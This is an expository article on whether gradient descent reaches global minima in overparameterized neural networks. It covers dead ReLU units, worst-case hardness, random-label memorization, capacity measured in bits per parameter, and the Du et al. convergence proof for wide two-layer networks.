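# Whether gradient descent finds global minima of the training loss in overparameterized neural networks

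## What it means for training to reach a global minimum

A neural network is a function made of many simple units, and its output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Engineers train a network by measuring how far its outputs on a set of examples are from the right answers, then changing the parameters to reduce that error. Nearly everyone does this with gradient descent or a variant of it. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the error at the current parameters, so its definition doesn't guarantee that it ends at the best possible parameters. Large networks still often fit their training data almost perfectly, and researchers have spent about a decade working out when and why.

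Write θ for the list of all parameters and f(θ, x) for the network's output on input x. For training examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), the training loss is the average error

L(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(θ, x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(θ, xₙ), yₙ)],

where ℓ scores a single example, for instance by half the squared difference between output and label. The data stay fixed, so L depends on θ alone, and one can picture it as a landscape with the parameters as coordinates and the loss as height. The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient descent repeats the update

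θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ),

where the learning rate η sets the length of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each gradient on a random batch of examples. Adam, a popular variant, also rescales the step for each parameter.

A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, as with a bowl. Every local minimum of a convex loss is a global minimum, and gradient descent with suitable step sizes converges to one. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex, because weights in different layers multiply each other. It can have spurious local minima, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss although a lower loss exists elsewhere. It can also have saddle points, where the slope is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

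Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, give about the smallest example of a saddle, the network f = w₁w₂x trained to output 1 when x = 1. The gradient vanishes at w₁ = w₂ = 0, but the loss falls if both weights increase together and rises if one increases while the other decreases. The global minima form the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and there are no local minima that aren't global, so gradient descent doesn't get stuck from almost any random start even though the loss is non-convex. They also measured the loss of seven kinds of network along the straight line from the initial weights to the trained ones. The loss mostly fell smoothly, without the local minima that researchers had long feared. This is suggestive, but they had picked networks that already performed well, and drawing the line requires knowing where training ended.

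### Existence, arrival and choice

People often conflate three questions: whether any parameter setting gives the network zero training loss, whether gradient descent reaches such a setting, and which one it reaches if there are many.

Whether a network can fit its training set exactly depends largely on its size. A network is overparameterized if it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to do so. Most modern networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). Froese and Hertrich (2023) note in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* that a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs can exactly fit any training set in which no input appears twice with different labels, provided it has at least as many hidden units as there are examples.

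Proving that some weights reach a global minimum does not show that gradient descent will find them. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) makes this point explicitly before proving convergence for one class of networks. In an existence proof, the weights can be constructed using all the data at once, whereas gradient descent follows only the local slope, which can be zero where the loss is high.

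Gradient descent can fail to reach a global minimum even in a problem with one weight. Suppose a single unit, f = max(0, wx), is trained on one example, x = 1 with label y = 1, using the loss ½(f − 1)². The global minimum is at w = 1, where the loss is zero. If the random starting value is w = −0.3, the unit outputs 0, the loss is ½, and a slight change of w in either direction leaves the output at 0. The gradient is therefore zero, and w never moves, whatever the learning rate. Researchers call such a unit dead. If w starts at 0.3 instead, the gradient is −0.7, and with small steps w increases towards 1.

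Suppose the network adds up the outputs of m units. If the starting weights come from a distribution symmetric around zero, each is negative with probability ½, and all m units are dead with probability 2⁻ᵐ. That probability is 1 in 2 for one unit, 1 in 1,024 for ten and about 1 in a million for twenty. One live unit is enough to fit the data, since it can supply the whole output of 1. If k units are live and their weights sum to S, each receives the same gradient, S − 1, and every small step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηk, so the error shrinks geometrically. The extra units are not needed for a fit to exist, but they make it very likely that gradient descent finds one.

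The probability of one half holds for any single nonzero input, as Rister and Rubin (2020) show by symmetry in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*. In a network of k layers with n units each, they find that the input gets through all the layers with probability (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᵏ, so depth raises the risk of a dead start and width lowers it. A dead unit in the toy example cannot recover because there is only one data point, whereas in a real training set the update for another example may revive it. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) works through such a case and notes that ReLUs rarely stay dead throughout training.

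Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues (2017), in *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data*, proved a version with many examples. The inputs are d mutually perpendicular vectors, all with label 1, and an example's loss reaches zero once the output reaches 1. The network has k ReLUs that add to the output and k that subtract from it. A perfect fit exists even for k = 1, but SGD fails if there is an example on which all k adding units start out dead. With 1,000 examples, their bounds imply that SGD fails with probability at least 99 percent at k = 7 and succeeds with probability at least 99 percent at k = 18.

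The network with k = 7 has 14,000 trainable weights for 1,000 examples, so it is overparameterized by any ordinary count. It almost always gets stuck, though not far above the minimum loss. Each example trains separately in this set-up, and each one that no adding unit covers has a final loss of 1, so the average final loss is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.008.

The ReLU's zero slope for negative inputs can keep training from reaching a global minimum. Brutzkus and colleagues also studied the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope there. When a flat boundary can separate the data by label, the leaky network's loss is still non-convex, but every point with zero gradient is a global minimum, and SGD reaches one at any width.

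Which global minimum gradient descent reaches depends on the initial weights. In the toy problem with two live units, every pair of positive weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits perfectly. Gradient descent adds the same amount to both weights, so a start at (0.1, 0.5) ends at (0.3, 0.7), while a start at (0.2, 0.2) ends at (0.5, 0.5). A third unit whose weight starts at −5 keeps that weight throughout training. It outputs 0 at x = 1 but 5 at x = −1, which is not in the training set.

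Real networks show the same dependence on their starting weights. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the 50,000 training images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. From an ordinary random start, plain SGD reached 100 percent training accuracy and 84.8 percent test accuracy. They then repeated the run from weights first trained on random labels. Training accuracy was again 100 percent, but test accuracy was only 56.0 percent. The weights in this second run had moved only a short way from their bad starting point. When they added slightly altered copies of the images and a penalty on large weights, the two starts led to almost equal test accuracy, 94.7 and 94.2 percent.

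### Fresh examples, and losses that never reach zero

Test figures estimate the expected loss rather than the training loss. The expected loss is the average error over the whole distribution that the examples come from, and one can only estimate it, using examples that played no part in training. If the labels are coin flips, a large enough network can memorize them and bring its training loss to zero, but its expected loss cannot fall below a positive minimum because no predictor can foresee the next flip. When training passes over each example only once, the loss on each new batch, measured before the update, also estimates the expected loss.

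Results about expected loss do not carry over to training loss, or vice versa. In *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025) proved that for any fully connected network with ReLU-like units, SGD and Adam have a positive probability of never reaching the lowest expected loss. This is compatible with theorems that guarantee zero training loss. As Do, Jentzen and Riekert acknowledge, the result is weak for ordinary networks because it does not specify how large the probability is. Their proof that the probability approaches one covers only very deep networks.

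Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, is positive at every finite setting of the weights. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer, so it is zero only if that probability is exactly 1, which would take infinitely large outputs. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵘ), where u measures how far the output lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. The loss is about 0.007 at u = 5 and about 0.00005 at u = 10.

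Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analyzed gradient descent in this situation for linear classifiers on separable data. The weights grow without limit, roughly like log t after t steps, while the loss falls like 1/t. The direction of the weights converges very slowly to that of the separator with the widest margin to the nearest examples. For cross-entropy on data that the network can fit, then, "reaching the global minimum" can only mean that the loss gets arbitrarily close to zero as training continues. A network can classify every training example correctly long before the loss is close to zero.

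### Why worst-case hardness does not decide the matter

A proof from 1988 gives a reason to expect training to fail. *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, by Blum and Rivest, considers a network with two hidden units and one output unit, each of which outputs one of two values depending on whether a weighted sum passes a threshold. It proves that deciding whether any weights reproduce a given list of labels is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof encodes a known hard problem as training data. In that problem, one is given a list of subsets of some items and must divide the items into two groups so that no subset falls entirely within one group. An algorithm that could always train the network efficiently could therefore be used to solve this problem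 efficiently.

Later work extends this to ReLUs. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) shows that finding the best weights for even a single ReLU is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Froese and Hertrich prove that training a network with one hidden layer is hard even when the inputs have only two dimensions. Approximation is also hard in the worst case. Because it is hard to tell whether zero loss is attainable, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a loss within a fixed multiple of the minimum.

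These theorems show that every efficient algorithm fails on some data sets, but not that photographs or text are among those data sets. They also concern networks that are small relative to their data. Froese and Hertrich assume fewer hidden units than examples because a fit always exists otherwise. Blum and Rivest point out that a different network or input encoding may make a hard problem easy, and they give an example. A single threshold unit can fit any data that one variant of their three-unit network can fit, provided the unit also receives the products of all pairs of inputs, and linear programming can train it in polynomial time. Making the model bigger removes the difficulty in this example, and practitioners do roughly the same thing when they train very wide networks.

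### Strong and weak optimizers

Outside the overparameterized setting, the exact global minimum is too strict a target. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2024), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, studied ReLU networks that cannot reach zero training loss. They proved that the probability that SGD and Adam miss the exact minimum tends to one as the networks grow. Dead units are again the cause, but here greater width makes failure more likely. Although a wide layer is very unlikely to be entirely dead, it very likely contains at least a few dead units, and when the fit is imperfect, each of these could have lowered the loss a little further. The theorem does not establish how far the final loss is from the minimum, and they stress that it may be close. Jentzen and Riekert (2024), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient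 descent optimization*, found that local minima in such landscapes can have several distinct loss values, so it matters where a run ends.

The useful standard is therefore how near training gets to the global minimum. Gradient descent can be called a strong optimizer of a loss if training reliably gets near the lowest value that the given network can attain, and a weak optimizer if it stops at whatever adequate solution it happens to reach. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, disagree about which description fits. The answer depends on the network as well as the update rule. In the toy problem, the same rule leaves half of all runs at a loss of ½ when the network has one unit, but only about one run in a thousand when it has ten. Strength in this sense also does not determine which minimum training finds. The two CIFAR-10 runs that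 began from different weights both fitted every training picture, but their test results differed by almost 29 percentage points.

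## Fitting random labels, and how much a network can fit

Regularities in photographs may make it much easier for a network to fit their correct labels, since whatever identifies one cat helps identify the next. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) removed this advantage in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by replacing the label of every training image with a random one. They kept the random labels fixed and trained the networks as before.

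### The random-label experiment

Most of the runs used CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training images fall into ten classes. The networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters. The convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, were a small AlexNet and a small version of Inception, with and without a normalization step. The others were fully connected networks with one or three hidden layers. Zhang and colleagues left the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and its schedule, at the values they had used for correct labels.

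Both versions of Inception and the deeper plain network reached 100 percent training accuracy on random labels. AlexNet reached 99.82 percent and the plain network with one hidden layer reached 99.34 percent, so they misclassified about 90 and 330 training images respectively. Test accuracy was about 10 percent, the same as guessing. Training took longer than with correct labels, but only by a small constant factor. The loss hardly moved for the first several passes through the training set, then fell quickly.

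They also altered the images in three ways: applying the same random shuffle of pixels to every image, applying a different shuffle to each image, and replacing the images with random noise. The networks fit all three. The loss started to fall sooner on noise and on separately shuffled images than on real photographs with random labels. They suggest this is because noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which makes it easier to give them different labels.

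On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network, Inception V3, reached 95.20 percent training accuracy on random labels, so it got about 61,000 images wrong. With correct labels and the same settings, it reached 99.53 percent. Zhang and colleagues did no tuning for the random labels and thought tuning would probably have closed the gap, but they didn't show this. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the random-label accuracy to 87.81 percent, and on CIFAR-10 it stopped AlexNet from converging on random labels. Because weight decay changes the objective, those runs are weaker evidence about how well SGD minimizes the training loss itself.

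The experiment is also evidence about optimization, although it is usually cited as a puzzle about generalization. No random label can be predicted from the others, and nobody designed the networks to fit this particular labeling out of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible for the CIFAR-10 training set. SGD still found weights that fit it, using only local gradients. A pattern in the labels therefore cannot explain why the optimization is easy, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the cause must differ from whatever makes trained networks generalize. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its last layer's weights brings the cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero.

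A simple proof shows that a wide enough layer of ReLUs can fit any labels. For n examples of d numbers each, Zhang and colleagues constructed a fit with only 2n + d weights. Their construction projects every example onto a line, sorts the resulting values, and gives each hidden unit a threshold just below one of them. The lowest example then activates only the first unit, the next one activates the first two, and so on, so one can solve for the output weights one at a time. For their CIFAR-10 images this takes 102,352 weights, far fewer than their networks had. However, all the hidden units in the construction share the same input weights, unlike those in ordinary networks, so the theorem does not guarantee that the networks they trained could fit the labels. Training those networks with SGD showed that they could.

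*Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that perfectly memorize the same random labels still make substantially different predictions on images outside the training set, so there are evidently many ways to fit the same labels.

### Enlarging the data set until the fit fails

Fitting one data set only gives a lower bound on what a network can fit. A label chosen at random from ten contains log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits, so the random labels for CIFAR-10 contain about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per parameter of the small Inception network. The experiment does not show how much more the network could have fit, or whether SGD would still have succeeded. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, point out that an optimizer may reach only some of the functions a network can express, which would make the network's effective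 capacity smaller than its nominal capacity.

Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee (2017) made an early attempt to locate the limit using very small networks. In *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks*, they trained a single hidden layer of softplus units, a smooth variant of the ReLU, on 100 examples. Each example had ten random numbers as input and an unrelated random number as its label. Gradient descent reached zero loss once the number of trainable weights (hidden units times input dimension) exceeded about 1.5 times the number of examples, which here means more than 15 hidden units. They observed this in a tiny experiment and did not prove it.

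*Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) looked for the limit in larger networks. It measured effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a given network and training procedure can fit perfectly. The researchers trained each network on a small random sample. If it classified every example correctly, they started again from new random weights on a larger sample, and repeated this until it failed. After a failure, they repeated the run with three other random seeds, in case the first was unlucky.

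A run could also fail because it stopped too early. To exclude this, they require that three conditions hold at the end of training:

- The gradient over the whole sample must be close to zero. They set the threshold separately for each type of network.
- The average loss must have stopped falling for ten passes over the data.
- The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, must have no eigenvalue below −0.01. A clearly negative one would mean that training had halted at a saddle point.

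Most of the measurements used 20 million synthetic images in ten classes, because ordinary image collections are too small to reach the limit of what a large network can fit. With random labels, the networks could fit far fewer images than they had parameters, though the number grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count. Requiring only 98 percent accuracy did not change the results much. Having more parameters than training examples, a common criterion for calling a network overparameterized, therefore does not guarantee that training can fit those examples. The network with 14,000 weights that got stuck on 1,000 perpendicular inputs was an artificial example of this.

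How much a network can fit also depends on its type. Convolutional networks fit more images per parameter than plain networks or vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches). With correct labels, they could even fit more images than they had parameters, which is unsurprising for a network that has learned the classes. They also fit more images per parameter than the other two types when the labels were random, so their filters seem to help with fitting even when there are no classes to learn.

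Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also report that SGD fits more data than gradient descent on the full training set, and about as much as Shampoo, a more elaborate optimizer that rescales its steps. SGD's advantage appeared with correct labels but not with random ones, so it is not clear evidence that the noise in SGD helps it find deeper minima. They suggest that the advantage comes from better generalization, since a network that has learned the real pattern classifies many of the added images correctly without memorizing them.

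### Capacity in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorization in bits rather than examples. This makes data sets easier to compare, because a label from 1,000 classes holds more information than a label from two. They trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. A trained model assigns a probability p to each sequence, and a suitable code can use the model to store the sequence in −log₂ p bits. If this takes 300 bits instead of 704, the model must hold 404 bits about the sequence, because random data contain no pattern from which it could have inferred them.

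They added up the bits for data sets of increasing size. The total grew and then levelled off, and they took its highest value as the model's capacity. For GPT-style models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, capacity came to about 3.6 bits per parameter, with individual models ranging from 2.9 to 4.2. The often-quoted range of 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters describes the whole study, which also includes runs on real text. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

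Three studies repeated the exercise in other settings. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured adapters, which are small sets of new weights trained on top of a frozen model. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, needed a capacity figure for small transformers that learn arithmetic. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, studied how quickly transformers memorize random strings of zeros and ones. Their figures differ by up to a factor of eight.

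| Study | What they trained | Random data | Length of training | Bits per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GPT-style models from scratch | 64-token sequences | 1 million steps of 2,048 sequences | 3.5 to 3.8 on average |
| Tan and colleagues | All weights of a 2.2-million-parameter model | 64-token sequences | 256,000 steps of 512 sequences | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | LoRA adapters on the same model | 64-token sequences | 256,000 steps of 512 sequences | 2.0 to 3.4 |
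| Song and Ye | Two-layer transformers, about 5,600 to 21,000 parameters | One label per four-token input | At most 5,000 passes over the data | 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Transformers with 1 or 12 layers | 100-bit strings | 80,000 or 200,000 steps of 256 strings | 0.5 to 1 |

Much of the spread probably comes from the training. When Tan and colleagues trained all the weights in the same set-up, they measured a capacity of 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, and the figure was still rising slowly.

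Nguyen and colleagues trained for fewer steps and showed some strings far more often than others. The kth most common string appeared with a frequency proportional to 1/k, roughly as words do in natural text. With 100,000 strings and 200,000 steps, the most common string appeared about 4.2 million times and the rarest only about 40 times. The loss was still falling when training ended. They also counted a string as fully stored once the model predicted 90 percent of its bits, and as not stored before that, so their figure could be too high or too low.

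Song and Ye chose training settings that suited their study of arithmetic but made memorization harder. They used strong weight decay and dropout, which randomly turns off a fifth of certain units at each step. Each example also had only one label to store, worth just under 7 bits. They did not test which of these choices lowered the figure, and they describe it as the storage achieved, not as an upper bound.

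They also measured how training time depends on f, the information in the data divided by the network's estimated capacity. For f between 0.02 and 0.51, the number of passes needed to reach 99 percent accuracy on random labels was about 12 · exp(11f), which is under 40 passes at a tenth of capacity and roughly 3,000 at half. The true growth is probably steeper, since the average leaves out runs that never reached 99 percent. If Zhang and colleagues' networks behaved similarly, we would expect the small slowdown on CIFAR-10, because a tenth of a bit per parameter is far below capacity.

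### A limit of the network or of the search?

Morris and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, since gradient descent may miss the global optimum. A parameter stored in 16 bits cannot hold more than 16 bits of information, and their models used a little over a fifth of that upper bound. Some of the remainder is certainly unusable, because many different weight settings compute the same function. It is harder to tell whether better weights exist that gradient descent fails to find.

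Gradient descent provably finds a global minimum in some networks whose hidden units square their weighted sums instead of applying a ReLU. The output of such a network is Σⱼ vⱼ(wⱼ · x)², which equals xᵀMx for a single symmetric matrix M. With d inputs, M has only d(d + 1)/2 free entries, however many hidden units there are. For 20 inputs that is 210, so a network with 40 hidden units and 800 trainable weights cannot fit more than 210 examples with random labels, except by coincidence. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues proved that the loss has no spurious local minima if the network has at least 2d hidden units and the fixed output weights vⱼ include at least d positive and d negative ones. Every saddle point also has a direction in which the loss curves downwards, so gradient descent from a random start converges to a global minimum. This holds for any data set, so if training the 40-unit network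 ends with a positive loss on 300 random examples, the cause is the architecture's limited capacity rather than a failure to find a global minimum.

LoRA adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to a frozen weight matrix. In a similar case from the adapter experiments, Tan and colleagues attached LoRA to a frozen network with random weights, and it stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, against 2.80 on a pretrained network. The random network's frozen output layer was too weak to give any token a probability above about 2 percent, whatever the adapter did. When they added one trainable number that multiplies the output scores, storage rose to 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than on the pretrained network with the same addition, so memorizing did not require the features learned in pretraining. Storage also varied with the adapters' placement. At about 37,000 parameters, adapters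 on the feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter and adapters on the attention layers stored 2.03. The cause of this difference is less clear, because on a larger model the attention adapters were also sensitive to the learning rate.

In other experiments, the limit clearly came from training, because if the same network stores 30 percent more after longer training, weights that store more existed all along. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that inadequate training explains much of the earlier literature. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, for up to 40,000 passes through the data, and searched extensively over hyperparameters. For each number of facts N, from 45 to 49,920, they looked for the narrowest network that could learn all of them. The necessary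 width grew only with the logarithm of N. Other studies found linear growth in parameters, which Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues attribute to short training and limited tuning.

Basareh and colleagues count the embedding table separately from the other weights. The table has a trainable row for every entity and relation, so it grows with the data. The other weights grow as the square of log N, while N random facts contain at least N bits, so for large N the table must hold most of the information. Their result is good evidence that heavy tuning lets gradient descent find smaller solutions, but it does not show that a few more parameters can hold exponentially more facts, and it does not refute a limit of a few bits per parameter overall.

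Existence theorems don't settle how close training gets to the optimum either, because they can require more precision than real networks have. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that a transformer needs only about √N parameters to memorize N sequences with one label each, which seems to leave training enormously far from the optimum. But N yes-or-no labels contain N bits, so each of the √N parameters would need to hold about √N bits. For a million labels, that is a thousand parameters with a thousand bits each, which no network trained at 16-bit or 32-bit precision can represent.

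For ordinary networks, nobody can yet tell how much of the shortfall comes from the architecture and how much from the search. The checks that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues apply make it unlikely that their runs merely stopped early, but a run that passes all of them may have reached either a spurious local minimum or the best fit the network can achieve. SGD and Shampoo lost their lead on random labels, which is weak evidence for a shared limit in the network, but every optimizer tested is a local method and all of them could miss the same solutions. Showing that the search is partly responsible would require weights for the same network, at the same precision, that fit more random data than training has achieved, and none of these studies constructs any.

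## The proof for wide two-layer networks

Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent from a random start brings the training loss of a network with one hidden layer to zero if that layer is wide enough. This holds for any bounded labels, including random ones. The weights converge as the loss goes to zero, so the theorem also implies that a perfect fit exists, without a separate construction.

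### The network and the assumptions

The network takes an input x of d numbers and outputs

f(x) = (1/√m) · [a₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + aₘ max(0, wₘ·x)],

where m is the width. Each hidden unit r starts with a weight vector wᵣ of independent standard normal numbers and an output weight aᵣ that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Gradient descent changes only the vectors wᵣ, while the output weights keep their random signs. The loss is still non-convex, because the trained weights pass through the ReLUs. It would be convex if one froze the hidden weights and trained the output weights instead. Du and colleagues also prove a version in which both layers train, and the required width grows only by a logarithmic factor.

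The loss is half the sum of the squared errors on the n training examples. Using the sum instead of the average only rescales the learning rate. Inputs are assumed to have length 1 for convenience. A more restrictive assumption is that no two inputs are parallel. The network has no bias terms, so doubling an input doubles the output. If two inputs pointed in the same direction, the output for one would determine the output for the other, and the network could not fit unrelated labels. Real data sets rarely contain such pairs.

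### From weights to predictions

Many weight settings fit the data, but the predictions on the training set have a single target, the labels, as *Global convergence of Gradient Descent* (Du and Rangarajan, 2022) explains. The proof therefore tracks the predictions rather than the weights. We write uᵢ(t) for the prediction on input xᵢ at time t, and assume for now that the steps are infinitely small, so that t is the number of steps times the learning rate.

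Gradient descent then moves the weights of unit r at the velocity

dwᵣ/dt = (1/√m) · aᵣ · Σⱼ (yⱼ − uⱼ) · 1[wᵣ·xⱼ ≥ 0] · xⱼ,

where the bracket equals 1 if the unit is active on xⱼ and 0 if it is not. The gradient of uᵢ with respect to wᵣ is (1/√m) · aᵣ · 1[wᵣ·xᵢ ≥ 0] · xᵢ. By the chain rule, the rate of change of uᵢ is the inner product of these two vectors, added up over all units. The signs disappear because aᵣ² = 1, which leaves

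duᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ(t) (yⱼ − uⱼ), or in matrix form du/dt = H(t)(y − u).

The entry Hᵢⱼ(t) is the inner product xᵢ·xⱼ multiplied by the fraction of hidden units that are active on both inputs at time t. It measures how much a correction for example j shifts the prediction for example i. With a single training input, H(t) is the fraction of units active on that input. If no units are active at initialization, H(0) is zero and training never starts.

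The equation is exact, and it gives the speed at which the squared error falls:

d/dt ‖y − u‖² = −2 (y − u)ᵀ H(t) (y − u) ≤ −2 λ(t) ‖y − u‖²,

where λ(t) is the smallest eigenvalue of H(t). If λ(t) stays above some positive number, the error shrinks exponentially to zero. The loss may be non-convex in the weights, but it is a plain convex bowl in the predictions, and a well-behaved H(t) keeps the predictions moving towards the bottom.

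In a very wide network, the fraction of units active on both xᵢ and xⱼ is close to the probability that a random unit is. A unit is active on an input if its weight vector lies within 90 degrees of it. In the plane that contains xᵢ and xⱼ, the weight vector points in a uniformly random direction, and the two half-circles of active directions overlap in an arc of π minus the angle between the inputs. The limiting matrix H* therefore has the entries

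H*ᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ (π − arccos(xᵢ·xⱼ)) / (2π).

It depends on the inputs alone. Its smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, governs the whole theorem.

Du and colleagues prove that λ₀ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. For each input xᵢ, define a function of the weight vector w that equals xᵢ if a unit with weights w is active on xᵢ, and zero otherwise. Each entry of H* is the average inner product of two of these functions, so λ₀ can be zero only if some linear combination of them, with coefficients not all zero, is zero for almost every w. But the function for xᵢ jumps as w crosses the plane perpendicular to xᵢ. The other inputs have different planes, so near most points on this plane the other functions are constant and cannot cancel the jump. Every coefficient must therefore be zero, so λ₀ is positive.

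### An example with two inputs

With two inputs, both diagonal entries of H* are ½, and the eigenvalues are ½ plus and minus the off-diagonal entry. If the inner product is 0.5, the inputs are 60 degrees apart and the off-diagonal entry is 0.5 · (π − π/3)/(2π) = 1/6, so the eigenvalues are 2/3 and 1/3. If the inner product is 0.99, the inputs are about 8 degrees apart and the off-diagonal entry is about 0.473, so the smaller eigenvalue is about 0.027.

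The theorem guarantees that the squared error at time t is at most e^(−λ₀t) times its initial value. The error therefore falls by a factor of 1,000 within ln(1000)/λ₀ time units, which is about 21 for the inputs 60 degrees apart and 253 for the nearly identical ones.

For an infinitely wide network whose outputs start at zero, H(t) equals H* throughout training, and we can compare the bound with the exact solution. The error splits into two parts that shrink independently. The part the two examples share decays at the rate of the larger eigenvalue, and the part in which they differ decays at the rate of the smaller one.

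| Inner product | λ₀ | Time allowed by the bound | Exact time, equal labels | Exact time, opposite labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 21 | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.027 | 253 | 3.6 | 127 |

The bound is twice the exact time for opposite labels because the proof uses λ₀/2 in place of λ₀ to allow for changes in H(t). When two inputs are nearly identical, gradient descent fits equal labels quickly because each correction helps with both examples, but it fits opposite labels slowly because each correction for one example almost undoes the correction for the other.

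In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) used the same decomposition to explain why random labels take longer to fit than correct ones. They proved that if the initial weights are small and the network is wide enough, the loss after k steps is close to ½‖(I − ηH*)ᵏ y‖², where η is the learning rate. Training speed therefore depends on how the labels line up with the eigenvectors of H*. On pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the correct labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Random labels were not concentrated along those eigenvectors, and gradient descent fit them more slowly.

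### Why the matrix hardly changes

The exponential decay depends on H(t) staying close to H* throughout training. Du and colleagues prove this by showing that H starts close to H*, that small changes in the weights change H only slightly, and that the weights move only a small distance.

At initialization, each entry of H(0) is an average over m independent random units, so it lies near its expected value when m is large. A standard inequality shows that a width of order (n²/λ₀²) · log(n/δ) keeps the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) above ¾λ₀ with probability at least 1 − δ. For fixed λ₀ and δ, this width grows only slightly faster than n².

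During training, H(t) changes only when units switch on or off for some input. For unit r to switch for input xᵢ, its weight vector must move at least |wᵣ(0)·xᵢ|, the distance from its starting point to the switching boundary. That distance is the absolute value of a standard normal variable, so the probability that it is below a small R is at most about 0.8R. If no weight vector moves further than R, only about that fraction of units can switch for a given input. Du and colleagues add up the possible changes over all n² entries of H(t) and find that its smallest eigenvalue stays above ½λ₀ as long as R is at most a small constant times δλ₀/n².

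The proof must still show that the weights stay within this distance. The factor 1/√m in the network makes each unit's contribution and gradient small, and a weight vector moves at a speed of at most √(n/m) · ‖y − u‖. If the error decays exponentially, the total distance it moves is at most of order √n · ‖y − u(0)‖ / (λ₀√m). A wide network needs only a small movement from each unit because the effects of these movements add up.

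The error decays quickly only if the smallest eigenvalue of H(t) stays large enough, which requires the weights to stay close to their starting points. This in turn depends on the error decaying quickly. A proof by contradiction resolves this apparent circularity. Suppose some weight vector eventually reaches distance R from its starting point, and consider the first time this happens. Until then, every weight vector was within R of its starting point, so the smallest eigenvalue of H(t) was at least ½λ₀ and the error decayed exponentially. If the network is wide enough, this decay implies that every weight vector has moved less than R, which is a contradiction.

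The required width follows from comparing the two distances. The initial error ‖y − u(0)‖ is at most of order √(n/δ), except with probability δ, so the weights travel a distance of order n/(λ₀√(δm)). This must be smaller than δλ₀/n². Solving for m gives a width of order

n⁶ / (λ₀⁴ δ³).

Real gradient descent takes finite steps, and some units may switch on or off during a step. Du and colleagues bound the effect of those units separately. With a learning rate η of order λ₀/n², each step multiplies the bound on the squared error by 1 − ηλ₀/2. The required width has the same order as before.

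The proof also gives some information about which global minimum training reaches. In a linear model, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit nearest to its starting point. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, proved an approximate version for nonlinear models whose gradients change little near the start. With small enough steps, the distance the weights travel is at most the distance to the nearest global minimum multiplied by roughly the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of H. This factor is about 1.4 for two inputs 60 degrees apart and about 6 for the pair with inner product 0.99.

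### How far the required width is from practice

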